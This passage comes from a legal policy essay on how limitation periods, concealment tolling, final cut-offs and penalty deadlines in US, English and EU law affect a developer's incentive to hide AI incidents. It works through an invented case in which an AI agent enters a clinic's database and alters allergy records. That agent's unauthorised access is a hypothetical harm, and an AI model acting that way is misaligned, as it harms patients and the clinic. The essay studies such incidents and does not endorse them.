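Member states may not change the length of the three-year period, but they keep their own rules on suspending or interrupting it. A national rule on concealment could therefore still pause the period, but it would add little, because the period does not run until the patient has all three facts. She also faces a final cut-off at ten years, or 25 for some slow-developing injuries. The clinic cannot claim under the directive because only natural persons can.

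### Which facts the defendant has to hide

Concealment tolling matters most where the period runs from the act or the injury. The US Supreme Court applied it in *Bailey v. Glover* (1874), where a bankrupt man allegedly transferred property to relatives to keep it from a creditor and the family kept the transfers secret until the two-year limit passed. The Court held that the period starts only when the claimant discovers the fraud, provided the claimant was not careless and the defendants either concealed the fraud or committed one that was by its nature hidden. In *Holmberg v. Armbrecht* (1946), creditors of a failed bank learned only years later that a shareholder had held his shares under another man's name. The Court held that the doctrine forms part of every federal time limit.

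An agent's unnoticed change to a database is a good example of a self-concealing event. But *Bailey* concerned fraud, and both cases involved federal claims, whereas the clinic would probably sue for negligence under state law. Even the federal doctrine is less secure than it once was. The man in *Rotkiske* alleged that the collector had misdirected the papers on purpose, but the Supreme Court did not rule on that argument because he had not raised it properly in the lower court. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether the justices might eventually reconsider the doctrine.

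Under section 32 of England's Limitation Act 1980, a claimant who relies on concealment must first show that the defendant hid a fact "relevant to the plaintiff's right of action". Courts have read this to mean a fact without which the claim is incomplete. In *Canada Square v Potter*, the UK Supreme Court thought this reading made sense because a claimant who can already set out her claim has no reason to wait. The log entry that shows the agent entering the clinic's database would qualify. If the clinic already knew who had altered its records, an earlier episode of the same kind would not qualify, however much it would help at trial.

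American courts have disagreed about whether the defendant's name is such a fact. In a Florida case, a civil jury found that James Sullivan had arranged his wife's murder in 1987 and hidden his part in it, and awarded her parents $4 million. The parents had no grounds to sue him until the time limit had passed. The Florida District Court of Appeal (1995) "reluctantly" reversed the award because, under Florida law as the judges understood it, hiding a wrongdoer's identity did not stop the period from running. The court certified the question as one of great public importance. In *Holmberg*, the shareholder had also concealed only his identity, but the creditors could rely on the doctrine.

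The Florida approach would leave a serious gap for AI incidents. The clinic will often be able to see that something has altered its records, and may even work out that it was an AI agent, but the developer's name appears only in the developer's logs and the billing company's contract.

### Silence and the duty to speak

American courts disagree most about what the defendant must have done to stop the limitation period. Delaware, where many companies are incorporated, requires more than silence, as Michigan does. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Addresses Fraudulent Concealment and Indemnification in Post-Closing Dispute* (2025) reports the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling in *LGM Holdings v. Schurder*, a dispute over the sale of a company. The claimant must point to "an affirmative act of actual artifice" that prevented it from learning the facts or led it away from them. A misleading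 or incomplete account of the facts can be enough.

New York's highest court interpreted fraudulent concealment narrowly in 2006. Forty-two people had sued the Catholic diocese of Brooklyn over abuse by priests. They argued that the diocese should lose its time-limit defence because it had refused to report complaints to the authorities, moved accused priests to new parishes and paid off some complainants. The court ruled that this was not fraudulent concealment, since a wrongdoer does not have to confess in order to benefit from a time limit.

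The UK Supreme Court made much the same observation about confession but drew the opposite conclusion. The New York ruling is easier to accept on its facts, because those plaintiffs knew who had hurt them and when. A clinic that does not know an AI agent was ever in its database has a stronger case for more time, though the developer could cite the New York court's remark about confession.

English law requires the concealment to be intentional, but the motive does not matter. The UK Supreme Court discussed an earlier case about a solicitor who had consented to the dismissal of a client's claim against a doctor and did not tell the client. His concealment was deliberate even though he kept quiet out of embarrassment and not to protect his firm. The defendant also does not have to realise that the hidden fact supports a legal claim. Managers who keep the April log entry from the clinic because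 it is humiliating have deliberately concealed it, even if they never think of a lawsuit.

Section 32 gives claimants a second route when a breach of duty is deliberate and unlikely to come to light for some time. The court gave the example of a builder who knowingly lays bad foundations that later work will cover. This provision could apply to the developer if it knew that releasing the agent was a breach of duty, but knowing only of a risk is not enough.

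Arkansas has a version of a rule that falls between Delaware's position and England's, under which silence counts as concealment if the defendant had a duty to speak. Incident-reporting laws therefore matter to victims as well as to regulators, because a developer that fails to make a compulsory report has broken a duty to disclose. It is much less certain that the developer owed that duty to the clinic.

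The clinic could argue that legislatures require these reports to protect people in its position, and that a prompt report might well have led somebody to warn it. The developer would answer that the law required it to tell the state, not the clinic, that the legislature had already set a penalty for not reporting, and that a confidential report would not have informed the clinic anyway. The New York plaintiffs' complaint about unreported abuse did not help them. In Michigan the developer would add that it was not the clinic's fiduciary. No court appears to have decided whether failing to report an AI incident to a regulator tolls a victim's claim.

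In England the breach would instead help the clinic show that the developer's silence was deliberate. The UK Supreme Court held that a claimant need not prove the defendant had a duty to disclose to them, but that such a duty can be evidence of deliberate silence. A duty to report to a regulator is less direct evidence. Still, a developer that had a legal deadline for reporting an incident, and an employee responsible for meeting it, would find it hard to maintain that nobody had considered whether to tell anyone.

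Legislatures can also decide by statute how concealment affects the limitation period. According to the National District Attorneys Association's *Statutes of Limitations for Civil Actions for Offenses Against Children 2013 Update* (2013), some American states had by then extended the time for suing where an institution concealed evidence of a child sex crime. A similar clause in an AI reporting law could suspend the period for any claim arising from an incident until the developer told the people affected.

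### Diligence and the end of tolling

Tolling protects only claimants who take reasonable care, so it ends when they know enough to investigate, which may be well before they know everything. In Delaware, it ends when the claimant is on *inquiry notice*, meaning it has facts that would lead a reasonable person to look further. Section 32 similarly ends the postponement when the claimant discovers the concealment or "could with reasonable diligence have discovered it".

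The parties to the invented incident would not all reach that point at the same time. The billing company rents the agent, receives the developer's notices and can ask for records of its own account. If it saw an unexplained login in May 2027 and did nothing, its limitation period might start then. The clinic has never heard of the developer and has no reason to read its website. A patient with a rash has even less information, and most people in her position would probably be satisfied with the doctor's apology.

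When concealment tolls the limitation period, the time that passed before the claimant was on notice does not count against the claimant. If the clinic learned the truth in January 2029, two months before a March 2029 deadline, it would not be limited to those two months to file a suit. The trial judge in *LGM Holdings* reasoned roughly that the time left before the original deadline was enough, and the Delaware Supreme Court held that this was an error.

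The English rule is even more generous to claimants when the concealment begins after the injury. In *Sheldon v Outhwaite*, which the UK Supreme Court treated as an important starting point, the House of Lords held that section 32 still applies in that situation. The developer in the example found the log entry on 12 April 2027, six weeks after the clinic's claim accrued. The clinic would get its full limitation period from discovery, whereas a rule that only paused the period would count those six weeks against it.

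### Partial disclosures

A developer can tell the clinic everything, tell nobody anything, or do something in between. Under the rules above, if it tells nobody, the clinic's claim remains open in England and under any rule that doesn't start the limitation period until the cause is known. The claim expires in March 2029 in a state that counts two years from the injury and requires an affirmative act of concealment to extend the deadline.

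Now suppose the developer promptly sends a confidential report to a regulator but does not contact the clinic. Under a discovery rule the report changes nothing, because the start of the period depends on what the victim knew. In England, section 32 concerns facts concealed from the claimant, so a report to somebody else should not start the period there either. The report might even hurt the developer by showing that its managers had considered who ought to know.

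In Delaware or Michigan the same report would probably help the developer, since a company that informed the government within days is hard to accuse of artifice. The developer could comply fully with a reporting law, say nothing more, and still see the clinic's claim expire in 2029. Here too, no court seems to have ruled on an AI incident report. A legislature that wants confidential reporting without this effect would need to specify that a report to the state neither starts the victim's limitation period nor counts as disclosure to her.

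The regulator might then publish an anonymised summary, for example that an AI agent altered records at a healthcare provider in spring 2027. Thousands of providers could read it, and few courts would expect each of them to audit its database. But a clinic whose staff had already noticed strange allergy entries that March could connect them with the summary, and a judge might well start the clinic's limitation period on the day of publication. Under the European Union's directive, the summary should not be enough by itself to start the patient's period, because she would still need to know which business was responsible. Under section 303 of the AI LEAD Act, it might start her four-year period if she could reasonably connect it with her own reaction, since she would then know the cause.

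Publishing a more detailed summary would warn more victims, but it would also start the limitation period for more of them, including some who never see the summary but who a court later decides should have. Regulators could reduce this risk by contacting the victims they can identify before the summary is published.

A vague statement from the developer is perhaps the most awkward case. In June 2027, for example, the developer might post a notice on its website that "a small number of agents took unintended actions on third-party systems" and that it has fixed the problem. It would like the notice to be specific enough to put victims on notice but too vague to prompt lawsuits. That is risky under *LGM Holdings*, because an incomplete account can itself be the artifice that tolls the period. If the developer knew that the agent had overwritten medical records and wrote only "unintended actions",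 a Delaware court could treat the notice as concealment. The billing company, as a customer, would have more reason than the clinic to follow up, so the notice might start the limitation period for the billing company but not for the clinic.

A false reassurance is worse for the developer than a vague notice. The UK Supreme Court recounts a case in which a testing firm certified a cargo of gasoline using the wrong method. The firm repeated the tests correctly, found that the cargo failed, and told its customer that it stood by the certificate. The Court of Appeal held that the firm had deliberately concealed the new tests. A developer that wrote to the billing company in May 2027 that its agents had worked normally would be in much the same position, and would probably have committed an affirmative act even by Delaware's standard.

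### Why proof matters

If tolling works, waiting no longer helps the developer. Leaving aside any final cut-off, after three years of silence it is no closer to the end of its liability. It can start the period only by telling the victim.

In the $100 million example, perfect tolling has the same effect as abolishing the four-year limit. The expected cost of hiding the incident rises from $28.5 million to $55.6 million, which is still well below the cost of disclosing it.

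Tolling is weaker than this in practice because the claimant has to prove concealment, and the defendant holds most of the evidence. Suppose victims can prove concealment in only half of the cases where an incident comes to light after the fourth year. The expected cost of hiding an incident then falls to about $42 million, which removes half of tolling's effect.

Intention is especially hard to prove when the defendant did nothing, as English judges have acknowledged. Mrs Potter won partly because her lender called no evidence at trial. The judge inferred that a sophisticated lender must have decided at a high level what commission to charge and not to disclose it. Her agreement was also a standard form, and about 26,000 similar claims were active. An AI incident may leave no such pattern. The developer could say, sometimes truthfully, that an engineer closed the ticket and nobody senior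 ever saw it, so nobody decided anything. A company that wanted this defence could avoid discussing in writing whether to tell the victims.

Rules about evidence would help victims prove concealment, but those written so far are aimed at proving the defect. The European Union's directive obliges a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and if the defendant does not, courts must presume that the product was defective. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years after a model's release, and would let a court draw an adverse inference against developers that could not produce them. Neither measure creates a presumption that the developer chose to hide the defect.

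The six years also run from release, not from the incident. For an agent released in January 2027, they would end in January 2033, so the developer would still have to keep the record at the time of an audit in 2030, but not when a patient learned the truth in 2034. If the agent went wrong in its fifth year on the market, the developer would have to keep the record for little more than a year.

A discovery rule avoids much of this difficulty. The clinic has to show what it knew and that it took reasonable care, and most of the evidence is in its own files. It does not need to prove what anyone at the developer intended, and the developer cannot prevent it from relying on the rule by deleting logs or leaving decisions out of the minutes. The developer's lawyers would still dispute the start date, searching the clinic's emails for the first nurse who noticed that an allergy entry looked wrong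 and arguing that the two years began then.

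## Final cut-off dates and exceptions for concealment

A discovery rule gives a victim time to sue only if no final cut-off comes first. A cut-off usually runs from something the defendant did, such as selling a product, so it can end a claim before the victim knows of it, or even before she is hurt. Of the time limits, cut-offs therefore best fit the argument that developers benefit from staying silent about incidents.

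### The North Carolina wells

CTS Corporation stored chemicals at an electronics plant in North Carolina and later sold the land. Twenty-four years after the sale, neighbours and owners of parts of the site sued the company over contamination. State law barred any suit filed more than ten years after the defendant's last culpable act, which in this case was the sale. The right to sue had therefore ended 14 years before they filed, when the homeowners did not yet know that their well water contained toxic chemicals.

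In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), which Justia summarises, the plaintiffs relied on a federal hazardous-waste law that delays state time limits until victims discover the cause of their harm. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the law delays limitation periods but not final cut-offs. A limitation period starts when the claim accrues, but a final cut-off starts with the defendant's last act, because it reflects a legislature's decision that a defendant should be free of liability after a certain time. According to SCOTUSblog's *Court's narrow reading of Superfund's preemption provision leaves victims of toxic exposure*, two of the seven justices in the majority admitted at the hearing that they had only recently learned of the distinction.

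Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, wrote that the decision gave polluters "an incentive to conceal the hazards they have created" until the cut-off had passed, as SCOTUSblog reports. Her argument about groundwater pollution is the same as the one about AI developers. The case doesn't show that CTS responded to such an incentive, because the Court decided only which state time limits the federal law displaced.

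### What a cut-off is worth to the developer

Suppose a perfect discovery rule protects every victim in the $100 million example, but claims are cut off ten years after the incident. The cut-off saves a developer that hides the incident about $9 million compared with no time limit. An 18-year cut-off saves it about $2 million, and a 25-year cut-off less than $1 million.

These savings are much smaller than the $27.1 million the four-year limit was worth. But a cut-off is worth relatively more to a developer that hides incidents well. If the detection rate is 0.02 instead of 0.10, a ten-year cut-off reduces the expected cost of hiding by more than a third, from $20 million to $12.6 million.

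Most product cut-offs run from the product's sale or release, not from the incident. If the agent goes wrong nine years after its release, the developer has to conceal the incident for only one year, at an expected cost of about $9 million.

### Four cut-offs compared

| Law | Cut-off | Runs from | If the manufacturer hid the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | 10 years, or 25 for slow-appearing injury | Release, or release after a substantial modification | No extension |
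| UK product liability | 10 years | Supply of the product | No extension |
| Florida product liability | 12 years for most products | Delivery to the first buyer or lessee | Pauses while senior managers know of the defect and take steps to hide it |
| US small aircraft | 18 years | First delivery, or replacement of the part at fault | No protection if the manufacturer misled the regulator or withheld required information |

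Article 17 of the European Union's directive has no exception for concealment. Member states can hardly add one, because the directive preserves national rules on suspension only for the three-year limitation period and forbids stricter national rules except where it provides for them. The 25-year period doesn't help the patient either. She might have until 2052 if a wrong drug slowly damaged her kidneys, but her rash appeared at once, and hiding its cause gives her no extra time.

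The directive leaves claims on other grounds, such as negligence, to national law. A patient who learns the truth in 2040 might still have such a claim, subject to her country's time limit, but would generally have to prove the developer was at fault.

The United Kingdom's law is, on its face, harsher to claimants. Under *Limitation Act 1980, Section 11A* (1980), the right to sue over a defective product ends after ten years "whether or not that right of action had accrued". English law normally postpones a time limit when the defendant deliberately concealed a relevant fact, but subsection (4A) of *Limitation Act 1980, Section 32* (1980) excludes the ten-year limit from that rule. A manufacturer that forged its test results and kept the forgery secret for ten years could therefore escape this type of claim.

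Parliament evidently did not think every final cut-off had to work this way. Another subsection of section 32 lifts the 15-year cut-off on negligence claims for losses other than personal injury if the defendant concealed the facts. The clinic could therefore still sue for negligence in 2045 if the developer had deliberately hidden the incident and the clinic had only just found out. The patient could also try negligence, but she would have lost the easier claim, which does not require her to prove fault. Consumers have tried to get around the limit on that claim using other provisions of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2020) reported that the High Court rejected one such attempt.

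It is unclear whether the 1987 Act covers an AI agent that customers reach over the internet. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises Parliament on law reform, opened a consultation on proposals that would bring all AI systems under the Act. The proposals would also extend the cut-off to 25 years for latent harm, according to the Law Commission's *Product liability*. They would give the patient a claim that she may not have today. However, the cut-off seems to apply even in cases of concealment, since the published list of key proposals has no exception for it.

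A chapter in Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) argues that the ten-year limit often ends claims before injured people could reasonably have known that a product had hurt them. The limit also weakens their position in negotiations, because the defendant can argue about dates rather than about the defect. The chapter proposes a 25-year limit, at least for latent injuries. Extending that limit to every injury would remove most of what a developer gains from the cut-off, without anyone having to prove concealment.

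### Florida's exception for active hiding

Florida's legislature did make an exception for concealment. Section 95.031, as printed in the Florida Senate's *2022 Florida Statutes* (2022), pauses the 12-year cut-off for any period in which the manufacturer's officers, directors, partners or managing agents actually knew of the defect and "took affirmative steps to conceal" it. Suppose the developer delivered the agent in January 2027, and its chief executive had the logs doctored that May and kept up the deception until the clinic's audit in June 2030. If a court treated the agent as a product, the cut-off would move from January 2039 to February 2042.

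The pause can save a claim even if the person is hurt after the 12 years have passed. A trial court accepted that the Stimpson family had made a preliminary case that Ford concealed a defect, but it dismissed their claims because Mrs Stimpson's injury came too late. A Florida District Court of Appeal (2008) held that the dismissal was a mistake.

*For Whom the Statute Tolls*, an article in the Florida Bar Journal, explains that victims still need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and must show that people with authority over the whole company actually knew of the defect. After a 1978 Piper aircraft crashed in 2013, experts for the victims' families said the company should have known its design was prone to break up in flight. The court dismissed the case because this did not show actual knowledge. In *Romero v. Toyota*, a jury found for the plaintiff,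 but the judge set the verdict aside because rollover tests did not prove that Toyota actually knew of a defect.

Not every court has been so strict. In a case against Isuzu, a judge sent the question of concealment to trial based on public crash tests and a memo by a lawyer at General Motors, a competitor. The article does not establish whether such differences between rulings come from the facts, the vague wording of the statute or judges' preference for deciding cases on their merits.

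The engineer's log entry from 12 April would be better evidence of knowledge than a set of crash tests, but only if someone senior had read it. Like England's intent requirement, the exception gives executives a reason not to ask what is in the logs. Ordinary silence doesn't pause the cut-off, and under the statute, keeping trade secrets confidential is not concealment. AI developers keep a great deal about their models confidential, and a developer might argue that its logs are trade secrets.

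Like Florida, Illinois has an exception. According to CALI, the state cuts off builders' liability after ten years unless they engaged in fraudulent misrepresentation.

### Protection for manufacturers that report

The federal *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* (GARA) protects makers of aircraft with fewer than 20 seats from claims over accidents that happen more than 18 years after first delivery, unless the aircraft was on a scheduled passenger flight. A manufacturer loses this protection if it knowingly misrepresented required information to the Federal Aviation Administration, or concealed or withheld it. The information must be relevant to the aircraft's performance, maintenance or operation and causally related to the harm.

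In Florida, a manufacturer that knows of a defect and merely says nothing keeps the protection of the cut-off date, but under GARA it could lose that protection entirely if a regulation required it to report the defect. GARA also doesn't require the victim to show that an officer or director knew of the defect.

Victims still have to set out specific facts in their complaint and then prove them. *S 1458*, an earlier version of the bill in the U.S. Congress, would have required clear and convincing evidence, but the final Act omits that phrase. Proving these facts should be easier than proving why managers kept quiet, because a victim can compare what the manufacturer knew with what is in the regulator's files. She would still need the manufacturer's internal documents to show what it knew.

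GARA's exception covers only "required" information, and that limit matters for AI. If no law obliged the developer to report the altered allergy entries, a rule copied from GARA would still protect it after the cut-off. If a law did require it to report such incidents, the rule would also give it a reason to report near misses. A patient's family could sue even after the cut-off if the developer had failed to report a near miss and the same fault killed her long afterwards.

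GARA's cut-off also does not apply to people outside the aircraft, such as a family whose house it hits, or to passengers on board for emergency medical treatment. Congress evidently did not want the time limit to bind people who had not made an ordinary choice to fly in an old plane. In the invented incident, the clinic and its patients, who had never heard of the developer, are in much the same position as the family.

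Manufacturers' protection from lawsuits begins when an aircraft turns 18, so researchers can compare accidents among aircraft just under and just over that age to see whether losing the right to sue changes how often aircraft crash. The result would reflect the behaviour of owners and pilots as well as manufacturers, because people who can no longer sue may fly more carefully or spend more on maintenance.

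Accident rates are a poor measure of concealment, however. A crash becomes public whether or not the manufacturer reported the defect that caused it, and fewer crashes could result from better maintenance rather than more candid manufacturers. To learn whether the exception made manufacturers more honest, researchers would need to compare the defects they knew about with those they reported, before and after 1994.

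### When a model changes every few weeks

An aircraft has one delivery date, but a developer may update its agent every three weeks, producing more than 170 versions in ten years. If each version counted as a new product, a ten-year cut-off would always leave nearly ten years to bring a claim over the latest one. If all the versions counted as one product, the cut-off for every claim would fall ten years after the first release.

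The European directive takes a middle course. An ordinary update does not affect the cut-off, but a *substantial modification* starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. Product-safety rules may define what counts as substantial. Where they set no threshold, the change must meet two conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
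- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, apply the same approach to software updates and to AI systems that keep learning after release. The new period starts when the change is made.

An update that fixes a spelling mistake in a menu clearly does not restart the liability period. One that lets a text-only assistant log in to other companies' systems probably does, unless the developer foresaw the change in the first risk assessment. This exception gives the developer a reason to list every ability it might add later. Courts may not accept a vague list, but the developer has little to lose by trying.

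A defect can also appear late in the original product's life. Suppose an ordinary update in January 2036 introduces a fault into the agent released in January 2027. The developer is liable for defects in updates that it controls, but the cut-off still comes in January 2037, so a patient whom the fault injures has at most a year to sue. If the update made the agent more dangerous, the best evidence of this may be near misses recorded in the developer's logs. A developer that keeps them secret may hide both the fault and the start of a new ten-year period.

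A new period doesn't seem to revive claims over the old version. The directive counts the period from the release of the product that caused the damage, so if the 2027 version had altered a patient's record, a major upgrade in 2029 would not give that patient more time to claim.

Under GARA, by contrast, each replacement part has its own 18-year period for accidents it allegedly causes, whether or not it makes the aircraft more dangerous. A similar rule for AI would give a newly installed model its own period, without any argument over whether the change was substantial. But the rule would be hard to apply if a new model caused harm by using permissions that an older component had granted, or if the developer had retrained the whole model, leaving no separate part.

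Florida's section has no rule for modified products. A court there would have to decide whether the developer delivered the agent once, when the billing company first rented it, or again with each version.

### The case for finality

Aircraft manufacturers had a serious case for a cut-off. Small planes can fly for decades, so without one a company can face claims over designs that its current engineers never worked on. American deliveries fell from nearly 18,000 in 1979 to about 2,500 in 1985 and 1,300 in 1993, according to AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024). Cessna stopped making piston aircraft, and Piper entered bankruptcy. These figures do not show how much of the collapse came from lawsuits, but even some who stood to lose claims supported a cut-off. John Yodice, general counsel of the lobbying arm of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, testified that it had taken a leading role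 in backing the law.

The European directive's justification is that products age and safety standards rise, so it would be unreasonable to hold a manufacturer liable forever. This applies less well to AI models because few companies are likely to be running a 2027 agent in 2037, whereas a plane from 1978 may still crash in 2013. Most of the harm such an agent does will probably happen within a few years of its release, so a ten-year cut-off will mainly remove claims that victims discovered late. An honest developer whose victims learned of their injuries promptly gains little from it. The exceptions would be models built into long-lived equipment, and errors, such as a false allergy entry, that stay in a database for years before they hurt anyone.

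If developers still want the certainty of an end date, GARA suggests that lawmakers can offer one on condition that developers report honestly. The aircraft industry campaigned for GARA with that condition in it, and AIN still describes the law's passage as a landmark victory.

A harder objection is that any exception makes the cut-off less certain, because late claimants will allege concealment and the manufacturer will have to pay lawyers to answer them. In *Romero*, Toyota went through a full trial before the judge decided the claim was out of time. *For Whom the Statute Tolls* suggests that courts first allow a short exchange of evidence about concealment alone, and then hold a hearing on whether the exception applies.

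A reporting condition could shorten that hearing. A developer that had described the altered records to the regulator in April 2027 could produce the dated report, and the judge would not have to work out what its executives had been thinking. The parties might still argue over whether the report was complete.

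## Time limits on government penalties for failing to report

A developer that breaks a reporting law may owe the state a penalty, but the state has a deadline for claiming it. Regulators often have less time to seek a penalty than victims have to sue. In the invented incident, the clinic could sue until June 2032 under a two-year discovery rule, but California's right to fine the developer for not reporting might have expired in April 2028.

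A short time limit makes a penalty much weaker. At the rates used in the $100 million example, a one-year limit reduces the expected cost of a $1 million penalty from about $556,000 to $92,000.

### The federal five-year limit

The U.S. Code's *Time for commencing proceedings* (2021), usually known as section 2462, sets a general five-year limit on federal penalties, which runs "from the date when the claim first accrued". The limit would apply to a future federal AI reporting law if Congress set no other period.

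In 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sought penalties from two managers who had allegedly let a favoured investor exploit out-of-date prices in a mutual fund. The trading had stopped in August 2002, more than five years earlier, but the SEC argued that the five-year limit should run from when it discovered the fraud. Chief Justice Roberts (2013) rejected this argument for a unanimous court in *Gabelli v. Securities and Exchange Commission*.

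He reasoned that ordinary people don't constantly check whether somebody has defrauded them, whereas the SEC exists to look for fraud and can inspect advisers' books, subpoena witnesses and pay whistleblowers. He added that penalties are meant to punish, and that a judge would struggle to decide when "the Government" knew something, because an agency may have hundreds of employees in dozens of offices.

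The point about investigative powers is weaker for AI. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, no power to inspect a developer's logs. The office depends on what developers and members of the public choose to tell it.

An earlier ruling applied the same limit to a company that failed to file notices. In the early 1980s, 3M imported two chemicals without first notifying the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), because it wrongly believed it did not have to. 3M discovered the mistakes in 1986 and told the agency, which waited until September 1988 to seek $1.3 million in penalties. Judge Randolph (1994), in *3M Company v. Browner*, held that the five years ran from each violation, so the EPA was too late for imports before September 1983.

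The EPA had asked for a discovery rule. Randolph answered that courts developed such rules for people whose injuries take time to appear. He said a penalty claim does not require injury, so the EPA could have acted as soon as 3M broke the law.

3M was a sympathetic defendant because it had not known about the violations and had reported them itself. But a company that knew about its missing notices and kept quiet could use the same defence, unless the court accepted concealment tolling. *Gabelli* left open whether tolling can extend the five years, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2013) noted. JD Supra reports that the SEC had abandoned that argument. A developer that doctored its logs might therefore get less protection from section 2462 than one that merely said nothing.

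### The Spectrum coffee pots

Federal law requires companies to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) "immediately" about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and a regulation defines this as within 24 hours. Spectrum Brands tested that duty with a Black & Decker coffeemaker whose glass pot had a plastic handle that tended to break. Customers began to complain to its subsidiary Applica in November 2008. Judge Conley (2016), in *United States of America v. Spectrum Brands, Inc*, set out what happened next:

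| Date | What the company knew or did |
|---|---|
| March 2009 | An engineer examined a returned pot and found broken catches and a fractured screw mount |
| April 2009 | Applica ordered a stronger handle and told the factory to scrap its old stock |
| May 2009 | At least 60 complaints, including four burns |
| End of 2009 | At least 300 complaints, including 14 injuries |
| End of 2010 | Over 1,000 complaints, including 49 injuries |
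| April 2012 | The company reported the defect to the CPSC, after about 1,600 complaints |

Applica went on selling the old pots until they ran out. The problem was not fully hidden, because some customers complained directly to the CPSC. The commission forwarded eight of these complaints to the company, according to Judge Rovner (2019) in *United States v. Spectrum Brands, Inc*, and reminded it of its duty to report. A class action by customers in March 2012 finally led Spectrum to report the defect and recall the coffeemakers. By then it had sold about 159,000.

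The government sued in June 2015. Spectrum argued that if it should have reported in May 2009, as the government claimed, the five-year period had ended in May 2014. The government replied that the failure to report was a *continuing violation*, a breach that lasts until the company cures it. On that view, the period did not start until Spectrum reported in April 2012, and the government had until April 2017.

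Conley agreed with the government, and the Seventh Circuit upheld his decision in 2019. The penalty for late reporting was $821,675. Keller and Heckman's *Court Rules on Spectrum Challenge to CPSC Civil Penalty Authority* explains that Conley charged an amount for each complaint and raised it for every six months that Spectrum didn't report. The charge per complaint was $10 in the first six months, roughly Spectrum's profit on one coffeemaker, and $75 in the next six months, the coffeemaker's full price. By the last period it was $2,400.

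This is a concealment multiplier that grows with time, so it counters the temptation to keep waiting. The total was still modest, at about 5% of the legal maximum and about $5 per coffeemaker sold, or half the profit if the $10 figure is typical. The government had asked for over $30 million, including a separate penalty for selling pots after the recall.

### Why the violation lasted as long as the silence

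The Seventh Circuit reasoned that the duty exists to give the CPSC the information it needs to protect people, for example through a recall, and that the CPSC needs this information just as much on the hundredth day as on the first. The statute also releases a company from reporting only if the company knows that the commission has already been adequately informed. The judges took this to mean that the duty depends on what the commission knows, not on how much time has passed.

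They distinguished this from *Gabelli*, where a discovery rule would have delayed the start of the period because the government did not know about a completed wrong. Spectrum's violation was still going on, and the company could have ended it, and started the five years, on any day by filing a report.

A Minnesota federal court had reached the same conclusion in *United States v. Advance Machine* in 1982. *When Does A CPSC Late Reporting Violation First Accrue?* (2016), an article by the law firm Mintz, quotes the court's warning that under the opposite rule, a manufacturer could break the reporting law "without fear of punishment if it could successfully hide the evidence" for five years. The court's concern about consumer products is almost exactly the argument made about AI developers.

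Spectrum did not really deny the incentive but replied, Mintz reports, that this was a policy argument for Congress, not judges. It also accused the government of reading "unless", which introduces the exception that applies when the commission has been informed, as "until". And it pointed out that in the same statute Congress had described record-keeping violations as potentially "continuing" but had not used that word for failures to report.

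The objection about Congress has some merit, since legislatures write longer periods when they want them. *Gabelli* cites a food and drug law under which the government can seek certain penalties within six years of when it knew or should have known the facts, but never more than ten years after the act. When a court holds that a violation is continuing, no such outer limit applies. If Spectrum had never reported the handles and never learned that the CPSC was adequately informed, it would have remained open to penalties indefinitely.

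That is hard on a company that honestly thought it had nothing to report. Keller and Heckman complain that the threshold for reporting is already very low, and wonder whether nervous companies will flood the CPSC with reports. Conley's advice was "when in doubt, report". That is good advice for a coffeemaker company, which reveals little by reporting. An AI developer has more to lose from following it, because reporting a doubtful incident might also alert victims and rivals.

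Six years earlier, the same appeals court had found no continuing violation in *United States v. Midwest Generation, LLC*. An electricity company had altered five coal-fired plants between 1994 and 1999 without the construction permits that the government said it needed. The government sued in 2009 and argued that every day of operation without a permit was a new violation. The court held that each violation was complete when construction began. A permit application was useful only before construction began, when regulators could still demand better pollution controls, whereas a late report about a dangerous coffee pot could still prevent burns.

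This distinction matters because AI laws contain both kinds of duty. A rule that a developer must publish a safety assessment before releasing a model resembles the permit case, and a developer that ignores it probably commits a single violation on the release date. A duty to report an incident is closer to the coffee pot case, at least while the system is still in use. The comparison is weaker if the developer has withdrawn the system and it can no longer hurt anyone.

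### One incident or 1,600 complaints

The Seventh Circuit's second reason for its ruling was that Spectrum kept receiving new complaints. Each one gave the company another chance to reconsider and made the danger harder to dismiss.

Judge Manion agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning, and he relied only on the complaints. In his view, Spectrum committed a new violation each time it received enough information to require a report and did not file one within 24 hours, rather than a single violation that lasted three years. The last of these violations came in 2012, so the suit was in time.

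In the clinic example, the developer reads one log entry on 12 April 2027 and may never receive more information about the altered records. On the majority's main reasoning, the violation would continue until the developer reported. On Manion's view, it would be complete when the deadline passed, and the limitation period would run from then. If the same fault appeared at a second clinic in 2029, that would start a new violation even on Manion's view, but a developer that stopped investigating after the first log entry would be less likely to find out about the second fault.

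### How far the rulings reach

*Gabelli* binds every court in the United States on the meaning of section 2462, but it addresses only the discovery rule, not the continuing-violation question. *3M* binds federal courts in the District of Columbia. *Midwest Generation* and the 2019 *Spectrum* ruling bind those in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

*Advance Machine* is a trial court's decision, so other judges don't have to follow it. The same is true of a 2016 Texas case about hazardous glass vases. Crowell & Moring's *Court Denies Michaels' Motion to Dismiss CPSC Penalty Enforcement Action* (2016) describes the Texas court as finding that a failure to report is a continuing violation, but Mintz thought it unclear whether the judge had decided the legal question or only let the case proceed. Federal trial judges in Florida and West Virginia have since cited the *Spectrum* appeal, so its influence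 extends beyond the three states.

None of these rulings binds a court deciding a penalty under a state or European AI law. Lawyers can cite them for their reasoning, but a California court will interpret SB 53 under California law.

### California

SB 53 has no limitation clause, so California's Code of Civil Procedure sets the deadline. Section 338 allows three years to sue over a liability created by statute, but excludes penalties. Section 340 allows one year to sue for a penalty owed to the people of the state. SB 53's fine, which only the Attorney General can seek, appears to fit section 340. An Attorney General who wanted three years would have to argue that the fine is not a penalty, although SB 53 calls it one.

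Section 340 has no discovery rule for such penalties. Section 338.1 of the same code gives agencies five years from discovery to seek penalties under hazardous-waste laws, and a developer would cite this as proof that California's legislature writes a discovery rule when it wants one. But California judges apply their own discovery rule to some claims, so the Attorney General could still ask for one.

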